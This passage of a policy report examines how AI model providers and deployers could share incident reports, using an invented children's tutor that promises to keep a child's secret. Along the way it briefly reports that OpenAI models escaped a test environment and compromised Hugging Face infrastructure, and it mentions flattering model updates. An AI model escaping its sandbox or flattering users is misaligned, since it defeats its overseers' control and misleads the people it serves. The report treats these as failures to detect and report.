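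When a provider reports a serious incident under the Code, it has to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. It then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that builds on a model can use the Commission's complaints channel if it believes the provider has failed to report.

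### Most failures fall below the legal threshold

Even with every rule in force, an AI tutor that promised to keep a child's secret would probably not trigger a report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission would count a psychological illness that stops someone from carrying on daily life. It would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it was significant and on a large scale. California and New York set higher thresholds, at the level of catastrophes.

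Recent cases show that harm can be an awkward test for deciding what to report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes an incident that OpenAI reported even though nobody stole anything and no measurable harm has emerged. TNW points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Herbosch warns that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable.

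An initial report may also leave many questions unanswered. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Schools and tutoring companies have time to prepare. The EU has postponed Article 26 along with other high-risk rules, and it won't apply to education until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 73*, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance on Article 73 as a draft.

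### Where deployers can report voluntarily

People usually complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites these figures and draws lessons from nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. A parent would similarly complain to the school or the tutoring company, and the model's provider would depend on one of them to forward the complaint.

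Wei and Heim found that some providers had no report form, and that existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred. A form for members of the public also isn't enough for a deployer. The tutoring company needs to attach its own instruction and its filter's decision, which a parent wouldn't have.

Developers share some information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and six companies have taken part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three categories of information they exchange: exploitable flaws, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.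 The Forum reports concrete improvements at member companies in the first year but doesn't describe them.

This exchange would do little for the tutoring company, which is not a member. The Forum limits the agreement to the most serious risks, and a tutor that keeps a child's secrets probably wouldn't qualify. The limit is reasonable because a narrow group of specialists can act on what they receive. The same reasoning supports a separate exchange for companies that make products for children, whose staff would know how to respond to a warning about secret-keeping.

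Public databases accept a much wider range of incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which all take submissions from anyone. An entry on Kumma, the talking bear, could alert other toymakers. Wei and Heim observe that these databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. A consumer group can record what a toy said, but it rarely knows what instructions the toy was given or which version of the model answered.

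Researchers have also proposed coordinated disclosure for flaws in AI models. In software security, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. A tester who discovers that a model promises to keep secrets could do the same, before any child hears such a promise. Wei and Heim note that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model than a security flaw is to patch, so the timing would have to differ. Because a complete fix may never come, publication should depend on whether deployers have a workaround, such as a filter or a changed instruction.

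### Learning from failures or punishing them

Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The goal influences most of the others. A system for learning needs people to report their own mistakes, but they are less likely to do so if the recipient can fine them, so few systems handle both learning and enforcement well.

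US aviation solves this with separate systems. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other staff can also report problems voluntarily to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

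Aviation's approach does not work everywhere. When the US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's success would carry over easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and the same model can cause harm in many unrelated industries. But reporting from a deployer to its provider is a smaller task than running a national system, and both companies benefit from a working product. They can learn from the reports they share, while reports of serious harm also go to an authority.

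The Frontier Model Forum would exclude most near misses from mandatory reporting to governments. It argues that broad reporting duties would make important cases harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping these duties narrow because they would have to comply with them, but the concern is reasonable if the government office receiving the reports has few staff.

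A provider, by contrast, should want reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The tutor has a near miss whenever its filter blocks a bad answer. In the first invented example, the filter blocked 900 bad answers a month while 100 reached children. The company already records those 900 and could send the provider a monthly sample with children's details removed. The provider would have to remember that the sample leaves out everything the filter missed.

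Vague definitions cause trouble even when reporting is compulsory. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that their defects concerned safety. Several states exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. A rule to "report harmful behaviour" would invite similar arguments. Makers of children's products could instead agree on a list of events to report, such as a model promising to keep a secret from a child's carers, describing a method of self-harm, or introducing a sexual subject.

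A company that reports to several recipients should have to fill in only one form. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 overlapping requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which makes the data hard to combine. For spills and rail accidents, the US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards each report to the right agency. The tutoring company's software could send one report to the provider or reseller, with a copy to an authority if the harm is serious.

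### A report from the tutoring company

This invented case continues the example of Q-3. The tutoring company switched to the March version of the model during the Easter holidays of 2027. The provider had warned that this version promised more often to keep children's secrets. On 20 April, a nine-year-old told the tutor that a boy from an online game wanted to meet her and had asked her not to tell her parents. She asked the tutor to promise not to tell either. It answered, "That stays between you and me," and continued the lesson on fractions.

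The company had tested its filter on promises about secrets, but those examples all contained the word "secret", and this answer does not. Another safeguard picks up the child's mention of a meeting and alerts her teacher, who speaks to her parents that afternoon. The company then sends the provider this report:

| Field | The company's entry | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Version and route | Q-3 of 2 March 2027, through the provider's API; server filter 12 | Which other customers could be affected |
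| Settings | English, default reasoning, no web search; promise made at message 14 | How to set up the test |
| Safeguards in place | Provider's child-safety instruction; company's own instruction (attached); answer filter failed; adult alert worked | Which protections to examine |
| Redacted exchange | All 22 messages, with names, the game and the school replaced | What led up to the promise |
| Harm or near miss | Near miss: the teacher acted before any meeting | How urgent the case is |
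| Reproducibility | The promise appeared in 7 of 50 repeats | That this is not a one-off |
| Scale | 4 similar conversations in 120,000 since the switch | A rate to compare with other deployers |

The company should send the report within a day, even if it hasn't finished the repeats, because the provider may need to warn others.

### From the report to a warning

The provider first decides how urgent the report is. It should judge this by what could have happened, since only an attentive teacher prevented a meeting. It also searches for similar reports and finds 11 from six other companies. Most of those companies had seen only one or two cases and didn't consider them important.

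Next, the provider tries to reproduce the failure with the same version, settings and instruction. The provider has to keep that version available to its investigators even if customers can no longer use it. Under a comparable rule in Article 73, before telling the authorities, the provider of a high-risk system may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples include software updates and modified log files.

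If the provider cannot reproduce the failure, it should keep the report open. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not show up in 200 repeats, but with ten more reports the provider might find what the failures have in common.

In this case the promise does reappear, and the investigators look for the layer that failed. The other reports offer a clue, because several of the attached instructions tell the model to respect the user's wishes. The tutoring company's own instruction includes the line "Respect the child's wishes." The provider runs the conversation 200 times on each version, with and without that line, and counts the promises:

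| Version of Q-3 | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| March 2027 | 4 of 200 | 26 of 200 |

The line was almost harmless on the old version, as was the new version without the line, but together they produce a promise in 13% of runs. The provider would not have found this by testing the model with its own instruction, and the tutoring company would have blamed the update alone if it had compared only the two versions. The company also runs the 26 promises through its filter, which blocks five.

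The company can remove the line the same day, which cuts the rate from 13% to 2%. It can also return to the December version, which remains available until 1 June, and add the 21 missed promises to its filter tests. The provider can retrain the model, but that takes longer and could cause new faults, so the company will have to run its full retest on the corrected version.

The provider should warn other deployers as soon as it knows a workaround, without waiting for the retrained model. A useful warning would be short:

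> The 2 March 2027 version of Q-3 may promise to keep a child's secret if your instructions tell it to respect the user's wishes. Remove or qualify that wording, and run the attached 20 test conversations through your whole application.

The warning should go out through the same channels as a change notice, and resellers should forward it to their own customers. It should not name the company that reported the fault. Deployers should reply with their test results, because results from a tutor with a different instruction may show that the cause is broader than one line.

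A similar warning might have helped other toymakers when PIRG published its findings on Kumma. The maker of the Alilo bunny, for example, could have tested its toy in long conversations, whichever model it ran on.

### Children's words in a report

The report about the nine-year-old contains sensitive information, and the provider does not need to know who she is. The company should replace names, places and anything else that could identify her, but keep her age group, the order of the messages and her way of writing, all of which may affect how the model answers. Because redaction can also remove whatever caused the failure, the company should rerun the edited conversation. If the promise still appears about as often, the company should send only that version. If it does not, an employee can write a fictional conversation with the same structure and test that.

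Evidence can be deleted before anyone asks for it. Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a provider may delete its own after 30 days. A deployer that discovers a pattern in old conversations may therefore have the only remaining copies. Data protection law may limit how long it can keep children's conversations, so it could save redacted versions and delete the originals.

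Some contracts prevent the provider from storing any prompts or answers. The provider then cannot recover a conversation from a request number or a narrow safety signal, so the deployer has to supply it. The contract should allow the deployer to submit a redacted exchange and the provider to keep it for the investigation, but not to use it for training. Otherwise, a hospital or school might have to negotiate permission while the fault continues. A reseller that shares no content with the provider needs a similar way to forward reports its customers choose to send.

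### Duplicates and dangerous details

A parent, a teacher and the tutoring company might all report the same conversation, and the reseller might forward it again. The provider should count one incident but keep all the accounts, because each may contain something new. For example, in a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife that Wei and Heim cite, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that other people had already reported. If the tutoring company's software created a random case number and showed it to the school, the provider could match such reports without using the child's name.

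Duplicate reports can also make a fault look more common than it is. If one alarming exchange spreads on social media and 40 people submit it, the provider still has one known case. The provider should count reports and distinct conversations separately, and use only the conversation count to calculate a rate.

A reporter's identity should normally be confidential, known to the provider but not to other deployers. An anonymous report is better than none, but the provider couldn't ask the sender for an instruction missing from the report or ask them to test a fix.

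The provider also has to decide how much detail to circulate. Wei and Heim distinguish information about security weaknesses, which attackers could exploit, from information about safety hazards, which others need so they can learn from it. The tutor's promise is mostly a safety hazard, and other companies can't check for it without knowing what triggers it. But the provider should withhold a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon, as it would in a release disclosure, and tell deployers only which versions are vulnerable and what protection to add. If a deployer has to check its filter against the prompt, the provider can run the test and return only the result.

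## What would make providers and deployers share this information?

Most of the benefit of the tutoring company's report about Q-3 went to other companies that had built on the same model. The company itself spent staff time on the report and gave its supplier written evidence that its product had failed a child. A few invented figures show why another company might have kept quiet. Suppose a report takes $500 of staff time, and the company sees a 2% chance that the provider will respond by suspending its account, which would cost it $500,000. The expected cost of reporting is then

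$500 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,500.

If the fix is worth $3,000 to the company and $1,000 to each of 199 others, the report is worth $202,000 in total. But a company that considers only its own interests will not send it, because reporting costs the company more than $3,000. A credible promise not to suspend companies for reporting would cut that cost to $500, so the company would gain by sending the report.

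### Reasons for silence on both sides

Besides suspension, a deployer may worry that an investigation will find it caused the fault, as the tutoring company partly did with its line about respecting the child's wishes. A school may have forbidden the deployer to share pupils' conversations. A small deployer also has little hope of negotiating better terms.

Providers worry about lawsuits, because a failure rate they have measured shows that they knew about a danger. They also worry about rivals and the press. Anyone can now quote the 60% pass rate that Anthropic published for long conversations about self-harm against the company, while providers that publish no such figure are harder to criticise. But withholding information has legal risks too. Wyeth lost the Phenergan case partly because it knew of earlier amputations but had not strengthened its warning.

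Some providers also compete with their customers. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for education, so a tutoring company that tells OpenAI how children use its product may be helping a rival. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. Both companies' contracts protect the content of customers' conversations but let the provider use "feedback" without paying for it. An incident report contains both conversation content and feedback, so a deployer could reasonably want the provider to promise to use the report only for safety.

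### What the standard contracts promise

Small companies usually accept a provider's standard terms with a click. Under Anthropic's terms, the model and its answers come "as is", and the customer has to judge whether the answers suit its product. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms, but the terms contain no similar promise about changes to a model's behaviour. Customers must promptly tell Anthropic if someone has compromised or attacked their account, but they have no similar duty to report harmful answers.

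OpenAI's terms offer slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. It also promised to notify customers of any update that "materially reduces" what the services can do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and the version dated 1 January 2026 has the same deadline, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*. One person would need more than three of those five days to mark both sets of answers in the tutoring company's 770-prompt retest. An update that led the model to flatter children might not trigger the notice, because the model could still do everything it did before.

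A warranty tied to documentation would be more useful if the documentation included failure rates. But the warranty also gives the provider a reason to leave them out, because a customer could treat a published rate of 2% as a promise. The contract could prevent this by treating such rates as measurements made under stated conditions and holding the provider liable only if it misreported them.

The contracts also leave providers bearing little of the cost when something goes wrong. Both companies limit most liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the tutoring company had paid $60,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of an unannounced change (both figures are invented), it could recover at most 3% of its loss. The May 2025 agreement also required customers to cover claims against OpenAI related to their own applications.

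One existing clause shows how a contract could reward good practice. OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose that protection if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A provider could similarly share the cost of a harmful answer with deployers that had used its recommended safeguards and reported the problem promptly. To qualify, deployers would need to know which safeguards applied to their route, so the provider would have to disclose them.

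A simpler change would address deployers' fear of being suspended if they report their own failures. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and its terms make no exception for customers that report themselves. A provider could add an exception for unintentional failures reported within a few days, but it would still need the power to cut off a product that continued to endanger children.

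### When the buyer is a government

Governments can ask for terms that a tutoring company can't. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to request four things whenever they buy a language model: the usage policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) is one of the documents that followed.

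The memo's purpose limits its value for safety. It implements an executive order against "woke AI", so the feedback channel is for reporting untruthful or politically slanted answers, and it can be a general inbox. Vought describes what cards often contain, including risks and test scores, but sets no minimum contents. Agencies can also ask which kinds of output the safety filters block and what controls a reseller has added. For models bought through resellers, Vought concedes that the available information depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

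Vought's instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. A specialist quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) thought the instructions would support purchasing staff in asking harder questions, but wondered whether agencies would behave differently.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, later issued a stronger clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. The government can also run its own safety tests and stop using the model at any time. Will doesn't mention a required model card or a feedback channel,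 so an agency would still rely on Vought's memo for those.

Seven days is too long for some changes, since OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in less time. The duty also applies only to changes for the worse, so it might not have covered the tutor's "safer" replacement model.

The clause applies further up the supply chain than most contracts do. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that contractors must pass it on to subcontractors that develop or run a model handling government data. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report their own material violations within 72 hours.

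Even the US government had to compromise. The first draft of the GSA's AI contract clause, in March 2026, met strong opposition from industry. The June redraft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it, Will reported in August (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). When the final version appeared, some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

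Private buyers could copy the parts of GSA's approach that they have enough bargaining power to insist on. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, likes how GSA combines notice of a change with access to the new model and the buyer's own tests, but warns that a private company should not assume it has GSA's bargaining power. School software companies that bought access as a group might come closer to it.

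The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public bodies the most detailed contract text in Europe. The clauses require the supplier to hand over its test results, known risks, limits on accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups of people. If asked, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's own setting. It must also correct faults immediately and inform the buyer. The buyer can carry out an audit once a year or after any substantial modification.

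| Source of the terms | Information about limits | Notice of changed behaviour | Reports of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms | No promise | No promise | Customer reports attacks on its account |
| OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 | Services must match their documentation | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | Customer reports unauthorised access |
| US budget office memo | A card, with no fixed contents | Agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures | Users can report bias and untruth |
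| GSA clause | Guidance where compliance depends on how the buyer sets up the model | Within seven days, if the change is for the worse | Contractor reports its own violations |
| EU model clauses | Risks, test results and accuracy | New documents with each substantial modification | Supplier corrects faults and informs the buyer |

The European clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the 2025 revision was minor and that its commentary explains little about how to put the clauses into practice.

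The clauses would also put the tutoring company in a difficult position. A city that bought the tutor for its schools would sign them with the company, not with the model's provider. The company would then have to tell the city promptly about changes in the system, but under its standard terms the provider would owe the company nothing similar. To meet its obligation, the company would have to test constantly or persuade the provider to accept matching terms. Article 25(4) of the AI Act is meant to help with this for high-risk systems, once those rules apply.

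### Liability for failing to warn

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, but an injured child's family can sue without having a contract. The threat of such lawsuits could encourage providers to share safety information, provided that a company that warns its customers ends up better off than one that doesn't.

American drug law has a rule with that effect. A drug maker normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, and an adequate warning to the doctor fulfils that duty. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary", a phrase a federal appeals court introduced in 1966. The doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. If the same rule covered foundation models, a provider that had told the tutoring company about secret-keeping would have a defence that it would lack if it had said nothing.

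Many deployers, however, are not learned. A toymaker that opened a developer account in a few minutes has no equivalent of medical training. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos. Under the court's test, a supplier can rely on its customer to warn others if that reliance is reasonable and the supplier has either warned the customer adequately or knows that the customer already understands the danger. A model provider could therefore rely on a bank's compliance department more easily than on a toymaker it had asked no questions. This would give providers a reason to find out who their customers are and what those customers are building.

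Component makers have a different defence. Under the general American rule, a company that sells a sound component is not liable merely because someone built a dangerous product with it. The company can be liable if the component was defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. This rule is fair to a company that makes screws, but it could discourage a model provider from helping deployers. If the provider tests the tutor with the tutoring company's instruction, as it did when investigating the report about Q-3, a lawyer might argue that the provider took part in the design. Legislators could remove that risk by stating that safety testing and warnings do not count as participation.

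American courts have begun to consider whether a model can be a component. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and against Google as an alleged component maker. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

### The EU's new product liability rules

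The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The directive also covers component makers. If a defect in a foundation model made the tutor defective and a child was harmed, the family could claim the full amount from either the tutoring company or the model's provider. Neither could use a contract to escape liability to the family. National law and the contract between the two companies would determine which of them finally paid, so the clauses that protect providers from their customers would still matter.

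Several provisions bear directly on sharing information:

- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A company remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control, so a provider can't rely on the model having been safe at launch.
- A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. A provider that had warned against long conversations with children could use its warning to support that defence.

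Warnings protect providers less under the directive than under the learned intermediary rule because, according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider that sold a model that encouraged self-harm could not avoid liability just by disclosing the problem in its system card. The provider would still benefit from telling the tutoring company about known weaknesses, because the company could then design a tutor that is less likely to hurt anyone.

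The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A tutor that promised to keep a secret would create no liability if a teacher intervened before any of these harms occurred. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to prevent serious harm, but only a weak reason to report near misses. It may discourage reporting, because a court could order them to hand over their reports. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, though a company that built it into a commercial product could still be liable.

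Nobody knows yet how strong these effects will be. The first cases will take years, and judges will have to decide what safety the public can expect from a model that fails in a small percentage of conversations.

### A confidential channel modelled on aviation

US aviation offers the best example of how to protect people who report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed it. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

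The airlines' regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts can contact the pilot to ask questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date, and keep only an anonymous account. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert.

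The stamped slip helps protect the pilot if the FAA later discovers the violation in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days, and the violation must have been unintentional. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it excludes pilots with another violation in the past five years.

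The volume of reports shows that aviation staff trust the system. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved at the same time.

An AI version would need a different protection. Pilots feared their regulator, but a toymaker mainly fears losing access to the model, a penalty no government agency can waive. Providers would have to promise in their contracts not to suspend a deployer over an unintentional failure it reported within, for example, 10 days. As in aviation, the promise would not cover deliberate misuse or repeated carelessness. A deployer would also have to fix the problem or withdraw the product while it remained dangerous.

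The body receiving the reports should not be a provider or a regulator that can fine deployers. It would need engineers who could rerun a conversation on the right version of the model, so providers would have to give it access. It would also need funding that no single provider controlled.

A deployer's anonymity would be harder to protect than a pilot's. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but if only one of a provider's customers makes a talking bear, the provider might recognise that customer from one line of its instructions. The receiving body could reproduce the failure, write a new instruction that triggers the same fault, and send the provider only that. This would take time, so for an urgent fault the deployer might prefer to identify itself and rely on the promise in its contract.

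### Should sharing be compulsory?

Opponents of new mandates can point to earlier disclosure documents that few people received or read. Doctors rarely opened the federal model cards for health software, and most organisations seldom or never receive a software bill of materials (SBOM) with the software they buy. Requiring information to be sent also does not ensure that recipients have staff with time to read it.

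Compliance costs also take a larger share of a small provider's revenue. If preparing and updating a disclosure costs $300,000 a year, that is 0.001% of revenue for a provider that earns $30 billion and 15% for one that earns $2 million (these figures are also invented). Some small providers would leave the market, and deployers would depend even more on the few that remained. Requiring deployers to report could add to that concentration by giving the largest providers detailed information about thousands of smaller businesses, some of them competitors. Providers that feared liability might also ban uses such as products for children, as Google has, without preventing anyone from building them.

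These are good reasons to keep any mandate narrow, but voluntary sharing has had time to work and has left large gaps. Some providers have stopped disclosing information they used to publish, OpenAI gave half the notice its own policy promised before retiring GPT-4o, and incident reporting still lags behind other kinds of disclosure. Providers have published long system cards without any law requiring most of their contents, but a small deployer has no way to make them disclose the facts it needs.

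The case for requiring disclosure is strongest when the provider already has the information and the deployer cannot get it any other way. This includes the date of a change, the version of a server filter and the results of tests the provider has already run, all of which would cost little to share. Exempting providers below a certain size could spare them the expense of running new tests. The case for requiring deployers to report every near miss is weaker, because a company that fears suspension can comply by looking less carefully for failures. A regulator would find it hard to tell such a company from one whose product was safe.
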